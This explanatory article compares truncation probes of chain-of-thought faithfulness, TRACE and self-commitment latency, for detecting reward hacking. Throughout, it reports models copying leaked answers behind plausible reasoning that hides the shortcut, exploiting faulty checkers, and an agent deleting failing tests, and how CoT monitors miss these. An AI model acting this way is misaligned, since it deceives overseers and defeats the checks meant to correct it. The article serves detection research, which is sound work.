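# Verifier-based and reward-free probes of reasoning faithfulness: what each requires and when each can be trusted

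## What does a probe of reasoning faithfulness test, and what must it be given?

Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Models tend to do better on multi-step problems when they write it, and the people who supervise them can read it for mistakes or signs of a shortcut. This kind of supervision depends on the text reflecting how the model reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

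A model may settle on its answer first and write the reasoning afterwards. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for text that a model produces once its conclusion is already guaranteed. Lanham and colleagues argue that because such text does not change the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to describe where the answer came from. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning that takes part in the model's computation from reasoning that mostly rationalises the result.

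The simplest way to look for post-hoc reasoning is to cut a model's reasoning short and ask for its answer. If the model can already give its eventual answer after a tenth of its reasoning, the rest may have been unnecessary. These tests are called truncation probes, and how much they reveal depends on which kind of faithfulness one wants to measure.

### Three senses of faithfulness

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes three senses of faithfulness. Reasoning is temporally faithful if the model stops writing once its answer is recoverable from what it has already written, logically faithful if the stated steps entail the answer, and causally faithful if those steps actually produced it. Reasoning can easily be faithful in one sense and not in another. For example, a valid proof followed by a page of restatement is logically faithful but temporally unfaithful, and a short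 argument can be temporally faithful even if it is invalid.

The terminology is not settled. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use "validity" in roughly its logical sense and reserve "faithfulness" for a trace that reflects the information the model relied on. Their test for faithfulness is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues had already run a version of this test, inserting a mistake into one sentence of the trace and letting the model continue from there.

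Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set a stricter standard. The model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) must encode the content of a step, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. This standard is hard to meet even with full access to the model. When DeepSeek-14B was looking for security flaws in code, they found a direction in its activations associated with the step "identifies a vulnerability". Neutralising that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions (p = 0.051). This is borderline evidence that the encoding contributed causally to the verdict.

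Truncation probes measure the temporal sense. They also give some evidence about the causal sense, because if a model gives its final answer with none of its reasoning in view, it is hard to argue that the reasoning determined the answer. That evidence is limited, since a model that has to answer at once may reach the right answer by a different route from the one it takes when it writes at length. Lanham and colleagues also caution that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc, and that post-hoc reasoning can happen to be faithful. Truncation gives no information about the logical sense, because a model can need as much of a bad derivation as of a good one before it reaches its final answer.

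### Forced answering on one problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) includes this example: Beth bakes four two-dozen batches of cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? The worked solution has three steps. Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, 8 dozen is 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

Suppose a model writes those three lines and answers 6. The tester keeps only the first line. The kept part is called the prefix. The tester adds an instruction to it, such as the one Parekh and Goyal use, which begins "Stop reasoning now" and asks for the final answer based on what the model has written so far. This procedure is called forced answering. The tester repeats it with two lines kept, with all three, and usually with none or very little. Because a single forced answer is noisy, many studies draw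 several at each cut and record the share that match the target.

The result is a curve that plots the share of hits against the share of the CoT kept. In an ordinary run, the forced answers after line one might be 8, 24, or, by chance, 6. After line two only a division remains, so most of the forced answers should be 6. If the problem also includes "Hint: the answer is 6", the model can reply 6 without any reasoning, and the curve can start at the top and stay there. The three written lines may be identical in both runs, so someone reading only the text could miss the difference.

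The two families of probe differ in which forced answers they count as hits. A verifier-based probe counts those that pass a correctness check or earn a reward, while a reward-free probe counts those that match the model's own final answer.

### The first version was already reward-free

Lanham and colleagues' early answering test belongs to the second family. They sampled 100 chains of thought per problem on eight multiple-choice tasks, using a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned as an assistant. They cut each chain after every sentence and asked the model for an answer at each cut. They then counted how often that answer matched the one the model gave after the complete chain, without using the correct answer.

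The area over the curve, or AOC, summarises each task by measuring the gap between the agreement curve and perfect agreement. An AOC of zero means that truncation never changed the answer. AQuA, a set of algebra problems, scored 0.44, and the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The easy set of ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions, scored 0.02. That low score is little cause for concern, because the model got 96% of the easy ARC questions right with or without a chain of thought, so an early answer there probably reflects an easy question.

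Early answering measured a model's behavior across a whole task by checking whether forced answers matched the answer from the full CoT. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi et al., 2025) adapted it into TRACE, which tests individual responses and scores each forced answer by the reward it would earn. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang et al., 2026) uses no reward. It measures how early the forced answers settle on the model's own answer, so its reference is closer to that of the original 2023 method than to TRACE's. The evidence for it is much more limited, coming from 50 word problems and one 3-billion-parameter model.

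### Verifiers, loopholes and scores

A verifier is a task-specific check that scores an answer. For Beth's cookies it tests whether the number equals 6. Parekh and Goyal's verifiers match a number or an answer choice, run code against test cases, or compare the name and arguments of a tool call. (The verifiers in the title of Cobbe and colleagues' paper are something else: trained models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct.)

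Developers also use verifiers to assign rewards in training, and a verifier can be wrong. The proxy reward is the score that training actually gives, including any loopholes, rather than the score the designers intended. Wang and colleagues built a deliberately faulty maths checker that accepted the correct answer or any negative number, so it would give full reward to the answer that each person eats −5 cookies.

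Reward hacking means using a loophole to get the proxy reward without doing the intended task. It is explicit if the chain of thought (CoT) mentions the loophole, and implicit if the CoT looks like ordinary work. In one of Wang and colleagues' set-ups, the correct answer appeared before each question, disguised as a problem ID. The model learned to copy it while writing a plausible derivation that never mentioned the ID.

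A hinted context is a prompt that contains the answer or a cue to it, and an honest context is the same prompt without either. Shen and colleagues ran every problem in both contexts, adding only "Hint: the answer is X" to the hinted one.

AUROC and F1 are two common measures of how well a probe tells such cases apart. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other. If the hacked response scores higher in nine out of ten random pairs of one hacked and one clean response, the AUROC is 0.9. Random guessing gives 0.5. F1 measures yes-or-no verdicts and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). A detector that flags 50 responses, 40 of them correctly, when there were 80 to find, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62. Because AUROC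 doesn't depend on choosing a cut-off, as F1 does, a probe with a good AUROC may still lack a usable one.

Much of the testing uses GSM8K, the dataset that Beth's cookies come from. Cobbe and colleagues had human writers compose its 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of which are for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The format suits truncation because the solution is long enough to cut partway through, and the answer is typically a short integer that a model can state in a few tokens and a script can compare exactly. GSM8K is not a reward-hacking benchmark, as Shen and colleagues note, and any loophole in it is one that the experimenters planted.

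### What each test needs

Truncation is one of several approaches. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) divides most earlier work into methods that intervene on the reasoning and methods that use a second model to judge it. It adds a method that compares the written reasoning with the internal computation of the model that produced it. Three alternatives to truncation matter for comparison here.

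A counterfactual hint test changes or removes a hint and checks whether the answer changes. A judge is a language model that reads the chain of thought and rates it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave its judge, a small OpenAI model, the question, the options and the full response, but not the correct answer. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Parekh and Goyal trained one to recognise steps written after the answer became recoverable.

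| Input | Verifier-based probe | Reward-free probe | Counterfactual hint test | Judge model | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier or proxy reward | Yes | No | No | No | For training labels |
| Model's own final answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the response | No |
| Clean baseline for calibration | Yes | Yes | The prompt without the hint, or with another | No | No |
| Known hint | No | No | Yes | No | No |
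| Second model as judge | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Internal activations | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cutting and continuing the raw CoT | Yes | Yes | No | No | For training labels |

The activation-probe column describes Parekh and Goyal's version, which used forced answering and a verifier to produce its labels. After that, the probe needed only the text and a frozen copy of the base model to process it.

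A reward-free probe needs no verifier, but it still needs a baseline for calibration, because an early answer is suspicious only if it comes earlier than an honest answer would. Wang and colleagues take their threshold from the average score of the model before reinforcement learning, assuming it was not yet hacking. Someone who receives only the finished model may not have that earlier copy. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing against honest prompts for the same kind of task, or against paired prompts that differ only in the shortcut. This is easier to arrange, but the auditor has to know which prompts are clean.

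### Access to the raw reasoning

The last row of the table often determines which probes outside researchers can use. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access: internal activations, the raw reasoning trace, a summarised or filtered trace, and the explanation that a user sees. Judges can work with any of the last three, although a summary may omit hedging and backtracking that would help a judge. Truncation probes need the raw trace, and the tester must also be able to give part of it back to the model and make the model answer from there. A truncated summary won't work because it isn't a prefix of what the model wrote.

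Anthropic's current models meet neither requirement. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers can read only a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests that supply the start of the reply. The restriction covers every model in the line-up in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), as well as Claude Mythos 5.2.

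A further change stops new API accounts from editing the conversation around a block of reasoning. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* presents the change as protection against distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), but it would also rule out deleting a hint from the prompt while leaving the reasoning in place.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to return the raw reasoning text from gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, and adds that the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". The example request in OpenAI's reasoning guide now names gpt-6.2-astra, a hosted model, so the exclusion presumably applies to it. Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, a Korean-language documentation page, lists two fields for each step of thought in the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series: an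 encrypted signature and an optional summary. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported that when Google hid the raw thoughts in its Gemini app, a product manager called the change "purely cosmetic". The change is not cosmetic for a truncation probe, which needs the raw thoughts.

A partial workaround is to test a model with its thinking turned off. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, allows this at all but the highest effort settings, while Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do not allow it at all. The tester could then ask for step-by-step working in the ordinary reply, cut that working short, and request an answer in a follow-up message, much as Lanham and colleagues did. The result would apply only to the visible working, not to the hidden reasoning the model does with thinking on.

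The companies face none of these obstacles and could run either probe on their own models. Everyone else has to use open-weight models, as the published studies do. Shen and colleagues used a compressed 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a laptop, Wang and colleagues trained several small Qwen2.5 models, and Parekh and Goyal used 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1. For now, outsiders can only guess from these studies how either probe would behave on a current flagship model.

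## How does a probe that uses a verifier work, and what has it detected?

TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, is the main verifier-based probe. Wang and colleagues assumed that models exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the task. A model that has found a shortcut should therefore need less of its written reasoning to earn the reward, however long that reasoning is. The paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a summary from MCML, the Munich institute to which two of the paper's authors belong.

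The length of the reasoning is a poor measure of how much of that reasoning the model needed. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, length changed in much the same way whether or not the model was learning to hack. The KL loss, which measures how far a model has drifted from its starting point, did too. The TRACE score rose sharply in the hacking model but stayed flat in the non-hacking model.

### From a cut chain of thought to a score

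The tester starts with a prompt, a finished response and the reward function from training. They cut the chain of thought at set percentages of its length and force an answer at each cut by adding the markers that close the reasoning and open the answer. They leave the prompt unchanged, including any hint in it.

In maths, Wang and colleagues sample five answers at each cut, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how much a model's output varies between samples). They run each answer through the reward function and record the share that earn the reward. In code, they sample one program at temperature 0, which makes the model choose its most likely output. One program is enough for a graded score because each problem has several test cases, and they record the fraction the program passes. A program that triggers a planted loophole in the reward scores 1.

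The TRACE score is the area under the curve r(f), where r(f) is the average proxy reward when the tester keeps a fraction f of the CoT. This area, the integral of r(f) from f = 0 to f = 1, is the average reward across all possible cuts and always lies between 0 and 1.

Take the problem about Beth's cookies, with cuts at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning. A model that is working the answer out might earn average rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 at those points. Joining them with straight lines gives an area of about 0.43. If the prompt contains the answer and the model copies it, the rewards might be 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.98. (This area has nothing to do with AUROC.)

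The threshold is the model's average score before reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues take to reflect the effort normally needed to solve the easiest problems. If the trained model needs even less of its reasoning to solve a harder problem, they classify the response as hacking. With a threshold of 0.5, the first cookie response would pass and the second would count as a hack.

Scoring responses one at a time takes a lot of compute. Ten cuts with five answers each would require 50 extra generations per response, though each one is short.

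### Why TRACE keeps the loophole in the reward

The reward in this procedure is the proxy reward, faults included. Replacing it with a better checker would hide some of the hacks that TRACE is meant to find.

Suppose a model has learned that its maths checker accepts any negative number. Forced to answer early, it might say −5 at one cut, −12 at the next and −3 after that. An accurate checker would give all of these zero, so the curve would stay at the bottom and the response would look like a failed attempt at the problem. The faulty checker gives each of them full marks, and the curve starts high. (The answers also differ from one another, which is awkward for a probe that looks for matches with the model's final answer.)

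MCML describes TRACE as measuring how early a model can arrive at a correct answer. That is accurate when the loophole is a leaked answer, since the leaked answer is correct and would satisfy either checker. It is wrong for the negative-number loophole, where the early answers are incorrect but still earn the reward.

The proxy reward is also convenient because the developer already has it from training the model and does not need to know what the loophole is. The true reward is often unavailable. As Wang and colleagues define it, it would have to check that the reasoning is complete and sound as well as that the answer is right, and few developers can check that automatically.

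The drawback is that a failed hack earns no reward, so it gets a low score. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that could edit its own tests. If the agent deletes a failing test, it exploits the grader when the remaining tests pass but gains nothing when another test still fails. Detectors trained only on successful exploits were poor at ranking attempts above honest work on the same problem, with AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650. Training on attempts raised this to between 0.962 and 0.998. *HACKTRACE* describes TRACE but does not include it among the methods compared, though TRACE is unlikely to pick out failed attempts because its score is made up of rewards.

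### Planting the loopholes

To test TRACE, Wang and colleagues needed models that were definitely hacking, so they trained their own on maths and code problems with four planted loopholes.

| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer appears before the question, like a problem ID | Any negative number passes |
| Code | The prompt includes a full solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the keyword "else" passes |

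The maths problems came from Big-Math-Verified, a large collection with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues selected harder problems based on how often Llama3-8B, a small Meta model, solved each one in 64 attempts. They used 24,379 for training and 1,498 for validation and detection. The code problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic programming questions with test cases. After removing questions with fewer than six tests, they had 896 for training, 99 for validation and 1,302 held out. They looked for hacks in all 2,297, so some of the code results are for problems the model had seen in training.

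One maths prompt begins with "24." and then asks how many of the triangles formed by the corners of a cube are irregular. The answer is 24. The model made a mistake in its reasoning, reached 16 − 36 = −20, and noted that this was clearly incorrect. After what it called a re-evaluation, it settled on 24. When forced to answer early in its reasoning, the model could already give 24, even though the written reasoning looks like ordinary self-correction.

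A whole program is harder to disguise as an ID number, so the prompt in the code version openly labelled the solution and told the model to admit to cheating if it used the solution. Wang and colleagues expected this to help a monitor that reads the CoT.

They then trained models with reinforcement learning, mostly Qwen2.5 models of between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For each task they first trained a model without any loophole. They then trained a second model with the loophole until it earned more reward than the first, at which point they called it a hacking model. Most runs used the RLOO algorithm. A check with GRPO, another common choice, showed the same rise in the TRACE score when hacking began. In the GRPO run, the clean model's score fell during training, which widened the gap between the two models.

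Some loopholes were more realistic than others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the "else" loophole often produced implausible programs, some padded with long runs of if-else blocks, and that their implausibility made them easier for a monitor to spot. They expect loopholes in real training data to be subtler.

### Labelling the hacks

Measuring how well TRACE detects hacking requires labels that do not depend on TRACE. Wang and colleagues define a hacking response as one that earns the proxy reward but fails once the loophole is removed, and their test for this depends on the loophole.

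When the hint is a leaked answer, they replace it with a wrong one and check whether the model fails. They consider this stricter than deleting the hint, because a model that can solve the problem but trusts the hint anyway would still succeed without it but would be misled by a wrong one.

In one code example of this test, the problem asked for a function that finds the next bigger number with the same digits. Given the correct solution in the prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter model described a sensible plan and copied the solution, with no mention of cheating. When the prompt contained a wrong solution instead, the model still wrote about rearranging digits to make a bigger number, but then produced a program for an unrelated problem about numbers that describe their own digits.

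The test for a faulty reward is to run the same response through a repaired verifier. In one case, a model derived n = 22 but answered −22, which the faulty verifier accepted and the repaired one would reject.

Both tests require the experimenters to know what the loophole is, which they do in a study where they planted it themselves. TRACE can run without that knowledge, but to confirm a flagged response in a real training run, someone would first have to guess what the model was exploiting.

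### How well TRACE found them

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with CoT monitors, which are judge models that classify a response as genuine, hacking or unclear. They used Qwen2.5-72B as the monitor for maths and Qwen2.5-32B for code, where the texts were longer and the larger model would have needed too much compute.

In the first test, hacking and clean models answered the same prompts, all with the loophole present, and Wang and colleagues kept only the responses that earned full reward. TRACE had a higher F1 than the monitor for both kinds of loophole. Wang and colleagues report an improvement of over 65% in maths and over 30% in code. The negative-number loophole was especially hard for the monitor because a model could reason normally and add a minus sign at the end. TRACE detected it because the model already gave negative answers when its reasoning was cut off early.

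A weakness of this test is that all the hacks came from one model and all the clean responses from another. Training could have changed the hacking model in other ways, so a detector might do well just by telling the two models apart.

A second test avoided this by taking every response from a single hacking model, a Qwen2.5-3B trained on data with a leak in every prompt. At test time, only some prompts contained the leak. In maths, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7, mostly by detecting logical errors in the reasoning. In code, TRACE stayed at 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1, even though the prompt had told the model to admit to hacking.

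These results are better evidence than the first test, with one reservation. Wang and colleagues also counted successful responses to leak-free prompts as non-hacking, since the model had no leak to exploit. TRACE leaves any leak in the prompt when it forces an answer, so part of its score may come from distinguishing prompts that contained an answer from prompts that did not. That is easier than distinguishing models that used the answer from models that ignored it.

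The third test was closer to a real training set, in which only some of the data is likely to be faulty. The leaked answers appeared in about 25% of the problems, all from the Olympiad portion of Big-Math. In a separate run, the negative-number fault applied to 50% of the problems, with the instructions paraphrased to imitate a different source. The models learned to hack where they could, and TRACE's F1 score soon rose above 0.8, while the monitor's was again lower.

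### Would a better monitor have closed the gap?

Wang and colleagues tested maths monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. Bigger monitors did better in every setting, but going from 14 to 72 billion helped little. Stronger hacking models were harder to catch because they wrote better reasoning. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer a probe that relies on the model's own outputs and does not need an ever-larger monitor.

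I would be wary of reading too much into this.

All of these monitors come from a 2024 model family, so we can't tell from this comparison how TRACE would perform against a current flagship model reading the same text.

Another experiment suggests when a monitor is likely to be enough. The leaked answer was made harder to use by writing it as a calculation of up to three steps, so that 12 might become 3×3+3. Models took longer to learn to exploit the harder hints, but all reached rewards close to 1. The 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect use of the hardest hints, because the model had to do the calculation in its CoT, but it failed on direct hints, which need no working. TRACE is therefore most useful for loopholes that are trivial to exploit.

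For loopholes that take more work, Wang and colleagues suggest asking the model to finish its reasoning after the cut instead of answering immediately. Being able to finish quickly also indicates low effort.

### Using the scores to find a loophole

Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for the loophole itself, in the run where only some of the maths problems had leaked answers. They sorted the responses into two groups by TRACE score alone, using K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each item to the group with the nearest average. They then gave a language model samples from both groups and asked what distinguished them. It correctly identified the ID numbers. When they grouped the responses by the CoT monitor's verdicts instead, the language model did not find the loophole.

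In their prompt, Wang and colleagues told the language model that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts", which almost describes the loophole they present as unknown. The comparison with the monitor's groups still shows that TRACE sorted the responses better. It is unclear whether the method would find a loophole if the prompt did not describe what to look for, and they say that real loopholes may need more advanced techniques.

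### What TRACE needs in order to work

TRACE works less well if the model was already hacking before reinforcement learning, because the threshold is high and later hacks stand out less. This is a realistic concern with leaked answers, which a model may use without any training. The 3-billion-parameter model that Shen and colleagues tested had not been trained on a loophole, but when the prompt contained a hint, it typically settled on its final answer at the first cut.

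The same problem may have affected the code results. Wang and colleagues saw hacking from the earliest checkpoint they evaluated, which suggests that the model needed little or no training to copy a solution from the prompt. A raised threshold could partly explain why F1 was only 0.6 on code. They propose calibrating on a small set of examples believed to be free of loopholes, or using a percentile of the scores instead of the average, but they tested neither.

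TRACE also needs a chain of thought to cut short. With the "else" loophole, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped writing one and went straight to the program. Neither TRACE nor a CoT monitor could assess this case, and Wang and colleagues left it out of their results. Reasoning that disappears during training is itself suspicious, though, and a developer could notice it without a probe.

They name two other causes of high scores that need not involve a loophole. Models may overthink, continuing to reason long after they have the answer, or guess when a question offers only a few options.

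### The re-test with gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) reran TRACE as a baseline for their method, GRIFT, in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. Xinpeng Wang, the first author of the TRACE paper, is also an author of this one, so the check is not fully independent.

GRIFT uses gradients instead of forcing answers. Gradients describe how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a given text more likely. The idea is that copying an answer and working one out involve different internal computations, and that the gradients will differ even if the written reasoning looks the same.

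A gradient for the whole model would be very large, so GRIFT computes gradients only for small sets of extra parameters that it attaches to five layers. It selects the layers where the model's internal representation changes most from one layer to the next. A random projection then compresses the gradients to 1,024 numbers, which form the response's fingerprint, and K-means divides the fingerprints into two groups.

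The algorithm doesn't identify which group contains the hacks, so someone has to inspect the 16 responses closest to the centre of each group. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 did this instead of a human expert. GRIFT then scores every response by its distance from the two centres. If h is the squared distance to the centre of the hacking group and c is the squared distance to the other centre, the score is e^(−h) / (e^(−h) + e^(−c)), so responses closer to the hacking group score higher.

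This makes GRIFT slightly supervised, as Wang, Pham and colleagues point out, while TRACE and the monitor use no labels. GRIFT also requires access to the model's weights. Its labels are rough. In code, GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the inspected responses from the cleaner group to be genuine, but counterfactual tests put the genuine share of that group at only 55% to 59%. The judge did reliably identify which group was cleaner, which is all GRIFT requires.

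The re-test used the leaked-answer versions of the maths and code tasks and added AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with no planted hint, where a model can earn reward by guessing. The monitors were the same sizes as before. This table compares the F1 scores with those of the original single-model test.

| Test | TRACE | CoT monitor | GRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, maths | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 | Not tested |
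| Wang and colleagues, code | 0.6 | Below 0.1 | Not tested |
| Wang, Pham and colleagues, maths, early in training | At most 0.53 | At most 0.43 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| Wang, Pham and colleagues, code | About 0.6 | About 0.1 | About 0.8 |
| Wang, Pham and colleagues, AR-LSAT | About 0.6 | About 0.4 | About 0.8 |

The original study of TRACE and the re-test agree closely on code. Their maths results look contradictory, probably largely because they measured at different stages of training. The original study began measuring only after the hacking model had overtaken the clean one on reward. The re-test concentrated on the first steps of training, before hacking became dominant, when a model may use the leak on some problems and solve others properly.

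The comparison group probably matters too. In the re-test, a response counts as non-hacking if the model answers correctly whether the hint in the prompt is right or wrong. Both groups therefore seem to come from prompts with a leak, which removes the easy contrast between leaked and clean prompts. A model that can solve a problem by itself might still repeat the leaked answer when forced to answer at once, and TRACE would then flag a response that is labeled non-hacking.

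On AR-LSAT, the two studies define hacking differently. GPT-5 judged each response, and a correct answer with materially flawed reasoning counted as a hack. If a model reasoned at length, made a mistake and still reached the correct answer by luck, TRACE would give the response a low score because it used most of its reasoning, and that score would count as a missed hack.

GRIFT has a blind spot of its own. By step 20 of the maths run, 92% of the responses were hacks, and its F1 fell to 0.16. Wang, Pham and colleagues explain that clustering tends to produce groups of similar size, which fits badly when nearly everything belongs in one of them. They regard late detection as less useful, since a developer would want to step in sooner. (They also used both methods to filter data for further fine-tuning.)

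The F1 scores need careful interpretation because they depend on how common hacks are. In one maths sample from step 5, 109 of 370 responses were hacks, so a detector that flagged every response would have had an F1 of 0.46, not far below TRACE's best early score. By step 300 of the code run, 81% of responses were hacks, and flagging everything would have scored about 0.90, more than any of the three methods. These calculations assume that hacks are the positive class, as is usual. The ranking of the methods at a given checkpoint is more informative than their scores.

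### Evidence from other groups

No independent team appears to have repeated TRACE's detection experiments. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated benchmark of 517 coding trajectories, which tests how well language models spot reward hacks, and this makes replications of the original harder to find. Shen and colleagues did not run the original TRACE either, and they present their reward-free probe as a complement to it.

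Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) come closest to an outside check in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), also cuts the CoT and forces an answer, and they describe it as similar to TRACE. They cut the CoT at each token and compare the probability that the model gives its answer there with the probability after the full CoT. They measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and average it over all the cuts. A CIR near zero means that the reasoning hardly affected the answer. CIR does not use a reward, so it is closer to the reward-free family.

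Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems with rule-based scoring, without planting any loopholes. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. The model seemed to have decided on its answer before it started writing. On the tasks where its reasoning was least useful, it did about as well or better when trained to answer directly, so it had apparently never needed the CoT there. CIR rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

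This is a problem for TRACE's threshold, which relies on the score staying flat unless the model starts to hack. Wang and colleagues found that the score stayed flat or fell, but they were training on programming questions and on maths problems selected for difficulty. On many of the ReasoningGym tasks, a model could learn to give the right answer immediately without using a loophole. Its early answers would then earn more reward than before training, its TRACE score would rise, and the probe could flag it as hacking when it had only become better at the task.

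## How does a reward-free probe work, and what has it detected?

TRACE needs a reward function to score the early answers. Many tasks have no reward function, and an outside auditor rarely has the one a developer trained on. A reward-free probe instead compares the early answers with the model's own final answer.

The crudest reward-free probe needs one extra answer per response. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a probe that asks for an answer without reasoning and compares it with the answer given after a full CoT. A match scores 0, because the reasoning may have been post-hoc, and a mismatch scores 1. An average of 0.40 means reasoning changed the answer in 40% of the runs. The score doesn't show where in the text the answer changed.

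Self-commitment latency, which Shen and colleagues proposed in June 2026, fills in the points between no reasoning and all of it.

### From a cut chain of thought to a latency

The tester lets the model write its full CoT and extracts the final answer. They then cut the CoT every 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and sample five forced answers at each cut, at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt stays as it was, including any hint. If *a* is the model's own final answer, the self-commitment curve is

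c(t) = (number of forced answers at cut t that equal *a*) / 5.

Shen and colleagues summarise the curve in four ways. The main one is the commitment latency, the earliest fraction of the CoT at which c(t) reaches 0.8, or four matches out of five. The commitment range is the highest value of the curve minus the lowest. The mean uncommitted mass is the average of 1 − c(t) over all the cuts. It is close to Lanham and colleagues' area over the curve, but is calculated for a single response. The fourth is the share of prefixes where c(t) is below 0.5.

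Suppose a model writes 150 tokens about a word problem, once without a hint and once with one, and the five cuts give these invented values:

| Tokens kept | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(t) without the hint | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| c(t) with the hint | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the hint, the curve first reaches 0.8 at token 120, so the latency is 120/150. The uncommitted mass is the average of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The full set of summaries is:

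| Summary | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment latency | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Commitment range | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mean uncommitted mass | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Share of prefixes below 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

All four are lower with the hint. The range can mislead, since a curve that stayed at zero would also have a range of zero, even though the model never committed to an answer. This should be rare, because a model that has just read its own complete reasoning will usually repeat its answer.

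Latency is easy to explain, but it depends on a single point of a noisy curve. If the model has an even chance of matching its final answer at some cut, at least four of the five samples will match about 19% of the time (6 chances in 32). Suppose this happened at token 60 in the run without the hint, making the second value 0.8 instead of 0.2. The latency would halve, from 0.8 to 0.4, even though only two of the five samples at token 90 would match the final answer. The uncommitted mass would fall less, from 0.52 to 0.40.

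*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between available and stable answers. An answer is available at a prefix if the model can produce it when asked there, and stable if the model also produces it at every later cut. The study checked answers against exact arithmetic results, but the distinction also applies to a model's own answer. Despite its name, commitment latency measures availability, because it uses only the first crossing. A stricter version would use the first cut after which the curve stays at or above 0.8.

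### Fifty problems, with and without a hint

Shen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on the first 50 problems of the GSM8K test set, once with the hint and once without, for a total of 100 runs. They then tested whether the curve alone could separate the hinted runs from the unhinted ones.

The probe mostly distinguished hinted contexts from honest ones. The model typically needed almost three-quarters of its reasoning to commit to an answer in honest contexts (median latency 0.727) and next to none in hinted ones (0.032). The hinted run committed earlier in 43 of the 50 pairs. The AUROC was 0.878 for latency, 0.904 for the uncommitted mass and 0.926 for the range.

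With 50 runs in each class, a standard approximation that treats the runs as independent gives latency a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.95. Both of the other figures fall inside that interval, so these results don't establish that range is the best summary. Summaries of the whole curve would plausibly do somewhat better, though, because one lucky cut affects them less.

The separation was cleaner in the 40 pairs where the model answered correctly both times, with latency rising to 0.931 and the uncommitted mass to 0.980. Restricting the comparison to correct answers removes the explanation that the probe could have been detecting the difference between right and wrong answers. That explanation was plausible because a model that can't work out the answer tends to give scattered forced answers, and this happens more often without a hint.

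Part of the improvement comes from dropping four hinted runs in which the model answered incorrectly despite being given the answer. Their curves looked like ordinary uncertainty. If these four runs ranked no better than chance against the honest runs, including them would be enough to lower an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.88.

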